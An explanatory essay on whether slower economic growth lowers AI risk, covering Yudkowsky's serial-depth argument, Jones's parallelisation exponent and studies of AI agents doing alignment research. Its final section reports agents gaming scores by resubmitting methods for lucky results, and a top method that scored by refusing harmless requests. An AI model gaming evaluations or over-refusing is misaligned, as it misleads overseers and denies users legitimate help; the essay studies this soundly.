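# Does slower economic growth reduce existential risk from AI? The parallelisation and compute arguments

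## The argument and where it came from

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who study it disagree about whether economic growth increases or reduces this risk. The more common view is that growth reduces it, since richer societies can educate more people and afford more precautions. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argued the opposite in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, which he posted on 12 June of that year on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, where it drew 175 comments. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that was then one of very few groups working on the dangers of advanced AI.

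Yudkowsky was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Capability work is research and engineering that brings AGI closer, whether or not that AGI is safe. Safety work is the research needed to make AGI act as people intend. Participants in the 2013 debate called the product of capability work "unfriendly AI" (UFAI) and the product of safety work "friendly AI" (FAI, as in the title of the post). Yudkowsky thought the two kinds of work were in a race and that economic growth favoured capability work.

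He did not much like this conclusion. He had grown up on books that celebrated markets and technology, and he thought growth was plausibly the largest part of the difference between life in the twenty-first century and life in the Middle Ages. He wrote that "growth is good" would still be an excellent first approximation if the future were going to bring only more steady technological progress, but he saw AGI as an exception.

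### The steps

Yudkowsky wrote the argument as a few paragraphs of prose. Broken into steps, it goes like this:

1. How the future turns out depends mostly on whether safety work finishes before capability work does.
2. Safety work has more serial depth: more of its steps have to come one after another, so extra people speed it up less than they speed up capability work.
3. Capability work also gains more from extra computing power.
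4. Economic growth brings more people and more computing power to both.
5. So faster growth brings AGI forward by more than it brings safety forward, and slower growth gives safety work a better chance of finishing first.

Economists measure growth as the yearly percentage change in real gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces, corrected for inflation. Yudkowsky compared a world growing at 4% a year with one growing at 1%. At 4% an economy doubles in about 18 years, and at 1% in about 70. After three decades, the first has more than tripled, while the second has grown by about a third. He called the two worlds "Everett branches", after the parallel histories in one interpretation of quantum mechanics, but the argument doesn't depend on the physics.

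In the comments he offered what I think most readers would find a cleaner version.

If the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, would safety research have been in a better or worse position? Both worlds are equally rich, but one got there faster, so the comparison excludes the separate question of whether poorer societies are wiser.

A thought experiment from Vaniver, one of the commenters, illustrates the distinction between serial and parallel work. Would you rather have two copies of yourself work for six months, or one of you work for a year? Both options provide the same number of person-months. Two copies do just as well at testing a thousand variants of a program, because neither has to wait for the other. But if the job is a proof in which every lemma depends on the one before, the second copy has little to do. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of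 steps that people must do in order. Yudkowsky claimed that safety work depends mostly on serial depth, while capability work depends mostly on the total volume of research, whoever does it and in whatever order.

Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI systems. The 2013 post has a single sentence on why it matters, but the idea is older. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) worried that enormous molecular-scale computers would make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, later made a related point in his book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises it, more hardware means that developers need less understanding to build machine intelligence and are more likely to build it by brute force.

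The serial depth and compute arguments support the same conclusion independently, so either could be wrong without undermining the other. When a commenter brought up Moore's Law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips, Yudkowsky answered that the point about serial depth would hold even if chips improved at the same pace regardless of growth. He had been relieved when individual processors stopped getting faster, but was much less confident that a recession was good news. A reader can therefore accept that faster chips are dangerous and still doubt that economic growth is.

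### Why the argument needs serial depth

Slower growth doesn't reduce the risk merely by leaving more years before AGI arrives, as an example from Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, shows. Suppose unsafe AGI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AGI takes 2,000, and that the world now does 10 units of work on unsafe AGI and 1 unit on safe AGI each year. With no growth, unsafe AGI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, the world has done only 100 of the 2,000 units needed for safe AGI by the time unsafe AGI arrives.

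Dai worried that the shorter window leaves less time for something to change the outcome. But safety work reaches about 100 units out of 2,000 by the deadline in both cases, because it always gets a tenth of the effort. If units of research simply add up, growth changes the date of the catastrophe but not its probability, unless something intervenes whose pace doesn't depend on the economy.

Serial depth breaks the tie. A hundred units of safety work spread over a century can form a longer chain than the same hundred units squeezed into 35 years by more people working at once. If safety work suffers from the squeeze more than capability work does, the faster world reaches AGI with less of the safety problem solved. (The premise also has a formal version, in which research output rises with some power of the number of workers.)

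Yudkowsky did name one thing that was growing faster than the economy, the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He expected much of the help for safety work to come from this movement, and a slower economy would give it more time to grow before AGI arrived. This would favour slower growth even if both kinds of research could be done in parallel equally well, but only as long as the movement keeps outgrowing the economy.

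He also tried to answer the obvious objections in advance by arguing that each benefit of growth to safety work comes with a matching benefit to capability work. Growth frees up money for altruists, some of whom fund safety work, but it also funds the rest of the AI field, which was far larger. Growth might bring forward technology for making people more intelligent, but the same scientific progress would bring AGI forward too. More wealth means more geniuses, but they would work on both safety and capabilities.

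Katja Grace, who also wrote about AI risk, raised an objection he had not anticipated. In *economic growth and parallelization of work*, she accepted all his other assumptions but argued that growth makes research *less* parallel. If the population stays about the same, growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what several people would have done in parallel, without having to start again from ignorance halfway through. She argued that growth is therefore more like giving everyone more hours in the day than like speeding up time.

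Which of them is right depends on the form growth takes. Better tools that save time let researchers complete more sequential steps in a decade, as Grace says. Money that draws more people into AI adds parallel workers, as Yudkowsky assumed when he said that a wealthier planet would, other things equal, have more AI researchers. Real growth does some of both, and the growth rate alone doesn't determine the proportions.

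### What Yudkowsky expected AI to look like

The premise about serial depth came from a particular picture of AGI. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper from the same year, starts from an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In this picture, the first system to cross some threshold of ability might determine the future by itself. The race mattered so much to Yudkowsky because someone had to get safety right once, before anyone else built AGI to a lower standard.

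He also inferred from it what safety work would involve. A system that rewrites itself many times has to keep its original goals through every rewrite, and he thought the most likely cause of failure was the lack of a strong enough theory of how to guarantee this. Such a theory might have to establish properties of the whole system that every part must respect, which would make the work hard to divide among separate teams. A second problem was how to give the machine the right goals in the first place. He expected both problems to require mathematics and deep insight, but thought people could cobble together unsafe AGI from many pieces.

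Companies in 2026 build AI differently. Engineers set up a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure tunes those numbers on huge quantities of text, code and images. The engineers then train the system further on human judgements of its answers and on tasks that a computer can mark. Nobody writes the system's goals into it line by line, and a company can sell access to it without understanding how the finished network works. Much of the progress has come from more compute, more data and many separate engineering improvements.

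That is fairly close to what Yudkowsky expected of capability work, but safety work has moved further from what he expected. Some researchers still pursue mathematical theory, but much of the field now runs experiments on trained models. Researchers adjust a model's behaviour with further training, look for the internal mechanisms behind its answers, or try to provoke it into doing harm. Many of these experiments can run in parallel, and they need compute and capable models. So the premises about safety work most need rechecking.

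### What he did not claim

Yudkowsky did not propose slowing the economy. He called diverting effort from safety research to slowing growth "risky and ineffectual", and expected any such attempt to have very small effects. He also agreed with a commenter that research is such a small share of world output that almost any other influence could outweigh the growth rate.

His question was more personal. He had ideas for raising growth, such as a national network of self-driving electric cars, and had thought of collecting them in a post. He doubted that anyone would act on them, but he was reluctant to publish proposals that would leave everyone worse off if they worked. Other effective altruists were trying to raise growth directly, and he wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should join such efforts, given the chance, or stay out.

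Yudkowsky was also uncertain of the answer. He argued at length in the comments with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thought the effect was tiny and that other benefits of growth would far outweigh it. Yudkowsky named the claim about serial depth as the main weak point, and gave it odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 in favour. He said the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it. He still hoped that growth had many good side effects that together might reverse the conclusion, and he asked for at least one plausible example detailed enough to criticise.

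### The argument meets the economists

For six years the discussion stayed mostly among people who worried about AI. Economists had a different approach to whether growth is dangerous, and people eventually discussed both approaches together in a comment thread. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shared a draft model. In the model, faster growth raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, because richer people spend more on safety.

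On 3 November 2019 Issa Rice replied with six questions. One asked what Aschenbrenner thought of Yudkowsky's argument about parallel work and computing power. Another raised Wei Dai's argument for slower growth, that safe AGI is harder to build and gets less effort. The following May another reader, Alex HT, answered that the model did not address considerations as specific as Yudkowsky's. A few days later Philip Trammell, the economist who had supervised the project, discussed a different one of Rice's questions in the thread.

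Trammell later developed the model with Aschenbrenner. The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

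## Why dividing research among more people could favour unsafe AI

Growth economists also have a simple way to express Yudkowsky's premise about parallel work. Let N be the number of people working in a field, and suppose that the field's progress each year equals N to the power λ, where λ is called the parallelisation exponent. If λ = 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. If λ = 0.5, twice as many people make only about 41% more progress, and doubling progress takes four times as many people. If λ = 0, extra people make no difference, and progress depends only on how many years go by. Yudkowsky's premise is then that λ is lower for safety work than for capability work.

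### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent comes from the work of Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. The leading growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with ever more researchers should grow ever faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model that fitted the record. His later survey, *Growth and Ideas* (2004), gives the research equation as

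$$\dot{A} = \nu H_A^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here A is the stock of ideas and Ȧ is the rate at which researchers add to it. H_A is research effort, meaning the number of researchers multiplied by their skill, and ν is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries make today's researchers more productive. If it is negative, people found the easy ideas first and the rest are harder to find. The exponent λ describes how much a larger research effort adds at a single moment, for a given stock of ideas. Jones thought λ might well be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work.

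Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, called this the "stepping on toes" effect and gave two causes. Two researchers may discover the same improvement to inkjet printing without knowing about each other, or several firms may knowingly race to build the same computer chip because the winner gets a patent or a head start in the market.

Yudkowsky had a somewhat different cause in mind from either of these: serial depth, where steps must be done in order and a second person can't start until the first has finished. Duplication instead wastes one person's effort when two people produce the same result. Both lower λ, but not necessarily in the same fields. Races to the same result happen where there is money to be made, and AI companies spend heavily on building similar models while keeping many of their methods secret. Duplication could therefore be worse in capability work,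 even if safety work has the longer chains of steps.

### A worked example

Suppose that Yudkowsky is right about the exponents, and that λ is 1 for capability work and 0.5 for safety work. (These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate.) Both fields start out making one unit of progress a year. Both workforces grow at the same rate g as the economy, so that N = e^{gt} after t years. AGI arrives in year T, when capability work adds up to 100 units:

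$$\int_0^T e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{e^{gT}-1}{g} = 100$$

At 1% growth, e^{gT} has to reach 2, which takes 69 years. At 4% growth it has to reach 5, which takes 40 years. The safety work done by that date is

$$\int_0^T e^{gt/2}\,dt = \frac{e^{gT/2}-1}{g/2}$$

Safety work comes to 83 units in the slow world and 62 in the fast one. With no growth, AGI would take 100 years and safety work would reach 100 units.

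The extra 21 units change the outcome only if the problem needs between 62 and 83 units of safety work. If 50 units are enough, both worlds finish in time, and if it takes 90, neither does. So even in an example built to favour the argument, slower growth lowers the probability of catastrophe only by the probability that the requirement lies between 62 and 83 units.

The 29 extra years don't explain this by themselves, since capability work gets them too. What matters is how much safety work gets done for each unit of capability work. Dividing one rate of progress by the other gives

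$$\frac{\text{safety progress}}{\text{capability progress}} = N^{\lambda_s-\lambda_c}$$

where λ_s is the exponent for safety and λ_c the exponent for capability. With the numbers above, this is 1 divided by the square root of N. At the start, each unit of capability comes with one unit of safety. By the time AGI arrives, the slow world has doubled its workforce and gets 0.71 units of safety for each new unit of capability. The fast world has five times its original workforce and gets only 0.45.

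The growth rate affects the result here only when the exponents differ. If they are equal, the ratio stays at 1 and safety work reaches 100 units at any growth rate, however badly both fields parallelise. Wei Dai's example had the same result for the special case in which research adds up. The table shows what happens with other exponents.

| λ for capability | λ for safety | Years to AGI at 1% growth | Years to AGI at 4% growth | Safety work at 1% growth | Safety work at 4% growth |
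|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 69 | 40 | 69 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69 | 40 | 83 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 69 | 40 | 93 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 81 | 55 | 125 | 200 |

In the bottom row, capability work is the field that suffers from crowding, as it might if rival companies keep duplicating each other's research. Faster growth then helps safety a great deal.

The example leaves out Jones's φ. Including it changes how much effort it takes to reach AGI, but not which world does better, as long as φ is below 1 and each field builds only on its own ideas. The second condition fails when safety researchers experiment on the newest AI models, because their work then builds on capability work too.

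A power of N may also be the wrong way to model research that has to be done in sequence. In an interview with Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, Philip Trammell pointed out that Jones's model has no hard limit on how much research people can do in parallel. Even if progress rises only with the square root of the workforce, a large enough workforce can make it as fast as you like. Trammell thinks that can't be right. However many engineers you send to speed up an assembly line, there is a ceiling on the improvements they can make in five minutes. If safety work reaches a ceiling like this, its exponent drops to zero. Every further increase in the workforce would then bring the deadline closer without adding to yearly progress on safety.

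### Grace's objection and the speed of each worker

The argument so far assumes that the number of researchers grows in step with the economy, but Katja Grace's objection implies that it might not. With a stable population, she saw no obvious reason for the number of AI researchers at any one time to change much; each would just get more done. For example, self-driving cars would save researchers the hours they spend in traffic, and a better coffee lid would save them a little time.

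To include this, the model needs a second variable. Let q be the speed at which each person works, so that progress per year is

$$q \times N^{\lambda}$$

The speed goes outside the exponent because a person who works twice as fast finishes a chain of dependent steps in half the time, and nobody has to coordinate with anyone new.

If growth raises only q, both fields speed up by the same factor, so the ratio of their rates doesn't change. AGI still arrives after 69 years at 1% growth and after 40 years at 4%, but safety work reaches 100 units by then in both cases. The effect that Yudkowsky worried about disappears, even though safety work still has the lower exponent. If growth comes half from extra people and half from extra speed, the effect is smaller than in the original example, with 91 units of safety work at 1% growth and 78 at 4%.

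The model supports Grace's stronger claim, that growth makes research less parallel, only if N falls. Suppose a field does a fixed total of work each year, so that q times N stays constant. If everyone becomes four times as fast, a quarter of the people can do the same work. Capability progress stays the same, because with λ = 1 it depends only on the total. Safety progress doubles, because the fourfold speed quadruples it and, with λ = 0.5, having a quarter of the people only halves it. If the number of researchers instead stays the same while they all speed up, as in Grace's remark about a stable number of researchers, safety and capability progress speed up equally in the model.

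She had another reason to expect more than a tie, which the formula leaves out. Researchers retire, and their replacements start without their knowledge. A chain of research that takes 120 years at today's speed spans three 40-year careers, with two handovers. At twice the speed, it takes 60 years, with one handover. If each handover loses some understanding, faster workers lose less of it, and the benefit is largest in the field with the longest chains, which on Yudkowsky's premise is safety.

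The objection is weakest in assuming that q rises equally in both fields. Grace herself said that growth might speed up some of the things everyone does without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, though she didn't find this obviously true and regarded it as a separate argument. It seems a serious possibility. A mathematician today can find a paper or run a calculation far faster than one in 1950 could, but probably takes about as long to understand a difficult proof. Suppose that thinking takes up half the time in safety work and a quarter of the time in capability work, and that new tools double the speed of everything else. Safety work then goes 1.33 times as fast and capability work 1.6 times as fast, so safety falls behind even if neither field gains researchers.

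Jones's equation can't settle the matter because it puts skill and numbers under the same exponent, so doubling researchers' skill has the same effect as doubling their number. Jones and Williams instead applied λ to the amount of economic output devoted to research. In both versions, the same penalty applies whether growth makes researchers more productive or adds more of them. This simplifies the equations but assumes away the distinction Grace was drawing.

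### Whether growth adds researchers

Growth theory is more useful for judging whether N rises with the economy at all. In the simplest model in *Growth and Ideas*, a constant share of the workforce does research, so the number of researchers grows at the same rate as the population, regardless of income per person. Research causes growth in this model, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires growth to increase research.

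The share hasn't been constant. Jones's online list of his work, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, summarises a 2022 review in which he found that US growth had run well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years. He attributed this to more education, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of research in the world economy. More education seems closer to raising q, since it increases what one person can do, while a rising research share raises N.

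The number of researchers in a single field can also grow much faster than the population. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Nicholas Bloom, Jones and others calculated that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The world's population has about doubled since then. So a stable population doesn't guarantee a stable number of AI researchers, and Grace's assumption looks weak on this point.

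The direction of causation matters because Yudkowsky asked both whether the 4% world has worse odds than the 1% world and whether a well-meaning person should try to raise growth. If research drives growth, the 4% world probably has more researchers, since they are part of the reason it grows at 4%. That supports his answer to the first question but gives much less support to his answer to the second. His own example of a growth project, the network of self-driving cars, is a fairly good fit for Grace's account. It might well save AI researchers an hour a day, but it is less clear that it would create many new ones.

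### More copies or faster thinking

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and N and q are easier to tell apart for them than for people. N is the number of copies of a system that a company runs at once, and the speed q depends on how fast each copy produces output, which engineers call inference speed. Companies can trade one for the other on the same hardware. Processing the work of many copies together uses the hardware more efficiently, but each copy then waits longer for its next piece of output.

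Much of the recent theory about automated research treats progress as an increase in the number of researchers, N. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, models an AI that can fully replace human researchers. In its model, the number of copies equals the quality of the algorithms times the compute available for running them, divided by a constant. Doubling either one doubles the number of researchers without making any of them think faster.

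*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise treats efficiency gains as a form of population growth, because they let the same compute supply more research labour. But it disputes models that assume enough copies of a weak system can replace a strong one, which it calls implausible for AI research. Its own model measures capability separately, as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and whichever improves more slowly, efficiency or capability, determines the speed of AI progress. If that is right, a large increase in N may achieve little for a while, because the extra copies can't do the tasks that the existing ones can't. It would then matter a good deal whether those tasks are mostly in safety work.

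Allowing for the stepping-on-toes effect, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. In its conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, or about fivefold each year. The economy with 4% growth in the worked example needed 40 years to multiply its workforce by five.

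Suppose all of that effort came as extra copies, with the exponents from the worked example. After one year, each unit of capability progress would come with 0.45 units of safety progress, and after three years with 0.09. If the same effort came as extra speed, the ratio wouldn't change. The scenario starts when AI has already reached human level, so the question by then would be whether safety work can keep up with each more powerful generation of systems.

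Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, keeps copies and speed apart. In an *Appendix* on how better algorithms increase research labour, he assumes a parallelisation exponent of 0.7. Suppose that an improvement makes each word of output c times cheaper, and also makes each copy s times faster at that price. The same hardware can then produce c times as much in total, but each copy uses up s times as much of it, so the company can run c/s copies. Progress rises by

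$$s \times \left(\frac{c}{s}\right)^{0.7} = c^{0.7} \times s^{0.3}$$

Halving the cost per word alone multiplies progress by 1.62. Doubling the speed at the same cost per word multiplies it by 1.23, and doing both exactly doubles it. Doubling the speed alone is Grace's case of fewer, faster workers, with software in place of people.

Greenblatt's formula has a third factor, for how much useful work a system gets out of each word. He puts it outside the exponents, so a cleverer model works like a faster one and would help both fields equally. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* instead treats better algorithms as extra copies, which would favour capability work on Yudkowsky's premise. The same improvement could therefore make safety fall behind under the second approach but not the first. Real improvements probably combine both effects. In Redwood Research's *What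 does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt asks what further progress brings once AI matches the best people. He considers gains in ability, speed and cost together, since some advances make a system faster or cheaper without making it more able. He warned that the post was more speculative than most of his work.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the strongest case that q matters. It argues that producing insights is a serial process, so adding more copies of an AI system doesn't help. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could still get through a year of such work in a few days. The paper gives Yudkowsky only limited support, because it applies the point to capability research as well. It says that routine work, such as tuning settings, running scaling experiments and optimising code, can go on in parallel, while original work, such as developing new architectures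 and training methods, can't. Safety and capability research both contain some of each, so safety work would have the lower exponent only if a larger part of it were original. The conclusion comes from a theoretical model, so it is a reason to look for serial bottlenecks in AI research more than evidence of how large they are.

Trammell suggested that the exponent λ might change. People find it hard to divide a big project because ideas pass slowly between brains and each person only partly understands what the others are doing. Writing and the internet reduced this problem. AI could reduce it much further, because a company could build one integrated mind several times larger instead of hiring several separate employees. A fixed λ would then overstate the diminishing returns to adding research effort. Safety work would gain the most from this change if it is the hardest field to divide among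 people.

These models mostly assume an answer to whether copies or speed will grow faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that AI expands the research workforce as it gets "better and faster", so it counts both kinds of gain as a bigger workforce. This is reasonable for predicting total research effort but doesn't help distinguish N from q. One practical reason to expect N to grow faster, at least while companies keep buying chips, is that twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many copies. They usually can't make one copy think twice as fast, because today's language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it.

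However, safety researchers wouldn't have to choose the same mix of speed and number of copies as everyone else. If their work really is more serial, they could run fewer copies at higher speed and pay more for each word, while capability teams ran as many cheap copies as possible. The size and speed of the workforce would then grow differently in the two fields.

### What decides the sign

To allow for this, let a be the percentage by which a field's workforce grows, in people or copies, for each 1% of economic growth, and let b be the same for the speed of each worker. Each field has its own values, marked c for capability and s for safety. Faster growth then leaves less safety work done by the time AGI arrives if

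$$\lambda_c a_c + b_c > \lambda_s a_s + b_s$$

and more if the inequality runs the other way. Yudkowsky's original argument sets both a's to 1 and both b's to 0, which leaves only the comparison between λ_c and λ_s. If tools speed up coding more than they speed up thought, b_c may be larger than b_s, and growth can hurt safety even when the exponents are equal.

If growth affects safety and capabilities research alike, but safety research gains less from adding researchers, the effect on safety depends on how growth changes the number of researchers. Growth that brings in more human researchers or more AI copies hurts safety, because capabilities research benefits more. Growth that only makes them faster has no effect, and growth that lets fewer of them do the same work helps safety.

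## Whether safety research really is more serial

Yudkowsky expected safety work to be serial because its central theory would need insights that build on one another. Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, illustrated this with numbers. Suppose that making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces of 25 years each, and extra people can't shorten any of them. Even if the four pieces are done in parallel, the work takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, then research that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to make it safe, even if the same research completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

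In this model, growth matters only if it changes whether AGI arrives before safety work finishes, which takes 25 years. In the earlier worked example, AGI was 69 years away at 1% growth and 40 years away at 4%, so safety work would finish in time in both cases. If AGI needed only 36 units of capability work instead of 100, it would arrive after 31 years at 1% growth and 22 years at 4%, and safety work would finish in time only at 1%.

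Soares expected such long chains because, historically, technical fields have often built up around framings that are subtly wrong. A new generation tends to replace these framings, having learned the existing machinery young enough to find another way of looking at the problem. He saw this pattern in mathematical analysis and quantum physics. If safety needs three such changes of view, he argued, a rush of talent in the last five years before AGI won't supply them, and even 25 years is optimistic.

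He didn't think all safety work was serial. He counted observing existing models as parallel work, because many people can do it at the same time. Much of the field now experiments on trained models, so by his account much of it is parallel, but he didn't think the parallel work was the bottleneck.

So the disagreement is partly about whether safety needs a deep theory. Developers might instead get by with practical methods that are good enough for each generation of AI, and use each generation to help make the next one safe. This work is serial too, because nobody can test methods on a system that doesn't exist yet. But it adds new steps only as fast as capability work produces new systems, so faster economic growth doesn't automatically make safety work fall behind.

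### Capability work has chains too

Soares's example includes no serial requirement for building AGI, but the argument depends on how the serial requirements of safety and capability research compare. Capability research has serial steps too, since researchers had to learn how to train deep networks before they could find out what very large ones do. If the remaining work on AGI contains a longer serial chain than safety work does, safety work could finish first even though it parallelises badly.

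Yudkowsky answered that there are many possible designs for unsafe AGI and its builders need only one to work, so getting stuck on one design doesn't stop people working on the others. When Paul Christiano pressed him, he added that the case for the opposite claim, that safety work parallelises *better*, was even weaker. That seems right, but the two kinds of work might parallelise about equally well, which would be enough to remove the effect.

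Christiano compared the problem to building a dam that is safe only if its builders first understand it in theory. He argued that it would be strange to conclude that more engineers make the dam more dangerous just because one of them might stumble on a way to build it without that understanding. He also imagined a million extra knowledge workers who arrive for one year and then leave. They would make AI research more parallel only if a large part of the relevant work happened in that year. This objection was stronger in 2013 than it is now, when companies are spending heavily on research that might lead to AGI. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano appeared to reject the premise that safety work is more serial.

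Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a more specific doubt in a comment on the 2013 post, arguing that institutions such as peer review turn serial work into parallel work. A mathematician can rely on a theorem that others have checked without retracing the whole proof, so people can divide up a long argument. This helps once somebody has stated the theorem, but it helps less with Soares's chains, where researchers still lack the right concept.

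Vaniver suggested that people may overrate how serial their own field is. This is a fair worry about Yudkowsky, because he knew the dependencies in his own research much better than those in the rest of AI.

The commenter jimrandomh pointed out that a field saturated with money has used up its gains from parallel effort. This could reverse the argument even if both kinds of research are equally serial by nature. Suppose yearly progress in each field is N/(N + 1,000), where N is the number of researchers, so that progress levels off as the field grows. Doubling a field of 100 people then raises its progress by 83%, while doubling a field of 10,000 raises it by only 5%. If safety is the small field and capability the large one, growth that doubles both helps safety far more.

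Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. This is one sign that safety work is still on the steep part of such a curve, since the next few researchers could start on something new without waiting for anyone. It doesn't show whether any of those directions leads to the insights that Yudkowsky wanted.

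Wei Dai pointed to a different shortage, that of philosophical talent. He thought humanity had plenty of technical talent that safety work could eventually recruit, but much less untapped philosophical talent, which he expected would be needed to give AI the right goals. This shortage would look like serial depth, because if only 20 people in the world can make progress on a problem, hiring 200 others achieves little and most of the progress comes from waiting. But training more people who can make progress would ease the shortage, whereas it wouldn't shorten a series of steps that each depend on the one before.

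### Measuring the exponent

In the history of a field, the exponent λ is hard to separate from φ, the effect of past discoveries on new ones. If the workforce grows at a steady rate n and the stock of ideas at a steady rate g, Jones's research equation implies

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\varphi}$$

Suppose that the number of researchers grows by 10% a year and the stock of ideas by 5%. These rates fit λ = 1 and φ = −1, which would mean that people work together without any loss but ideas are getting harder to find. They fit λ = 0.5 and φ = 0 equally well, which would mean that crowding is the whole problem. The first reading would favour hiring many people at once, and the second would favour spreading the work over more time. Steady growth in researchers and ideas can therefore show that research has diminishing returns without showing whether crowding is the cause.

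An experiment could separate the two. One researcher would work on a problem for 50 hours, five researchers would work on it for 10 hours each, and 25 researchers would work on it for two hours each, so each group would spend 50 person-hours. If λ = 1, the groups would make equal progress, but if λ = 0.5, the group of 25 would make only a fifth as much progress as the person working alone. Testing Yudkowsky's premise would require running the experiment on both safety problems and capability problems and comparing the results.

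Recruiting enough people for this would be hard, but AI agents (language models that use software tools to work through long tasks) are easy to copy.

### Five agents and a leaderboard

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran many AI agents in parallel on one part of safety research. The work was done largely at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covered ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help).

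For each fault, they chose a small open model that clearly had it. Four agents wrote a shared survey of the literature. Then five others, each running Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring on three to five tests. These five posted their code and scores on a shared forum with a leaderboard, read what the others had done, and tried again, for up to 48 hours or until the scores levelled off. A monitoring model rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

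On all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models behaved better in almost all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

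The comparison was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people wrote one proposal and never saw a result, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so luck inflated it. A fairer test of human judgement compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs that didn't. The two groups did about equally well, so a shortage of experienced researchers' ideas wasn't what limited progress, at least on these problems.

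The experiment doesn't give a value for λ, because Chen and colleagues didn't vary the number of agents. In the closest test, they removed the forum, so that five agents worked on sycophancy without seeing each other's results. After 150 scored methods, the best one closed 17% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23% when the agents could share results. The difference could mean that part of the progress came from agents building on earlier results, which takes time as well as more agents. It could also be chance, because the comparison used only one run of each kind, and repeated runs of the same kind differed by more than this.

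There are also signs that the agents duplicate each other's work. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic approach. In a jailbreak test, five agents each started from a different human idea, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Copies of one model that read the same forum tend to converge, so a tenth copy may add less than a tenth person with different training would.

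More time didn't always help either. In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten faults at once in a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). They found their best method by the third day, then worked for another 80 hours and made 112 more submissions without improving on it. If they had lacked only serial time, those 80 hours should have led to a better method.

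Chen and colleagues tried one setup closer to how developers might use such agents. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The score covers only the ten faults the agent was trying to fix.

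All of this depends on good tests, and the experiments also show that tests can easily mislead. When agents worked against a single test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2% on one related test and made the model worse on another (−12%). In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission achieved its score partly by refusing more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had added a check for this, and the best submission that passed it scored less than half as much.

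The agents sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in most of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. They didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The trained models may also have lost some of their ordinary skills. Their instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, although the drops were within the test's margin of error.

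### Two papers without a leaderboard

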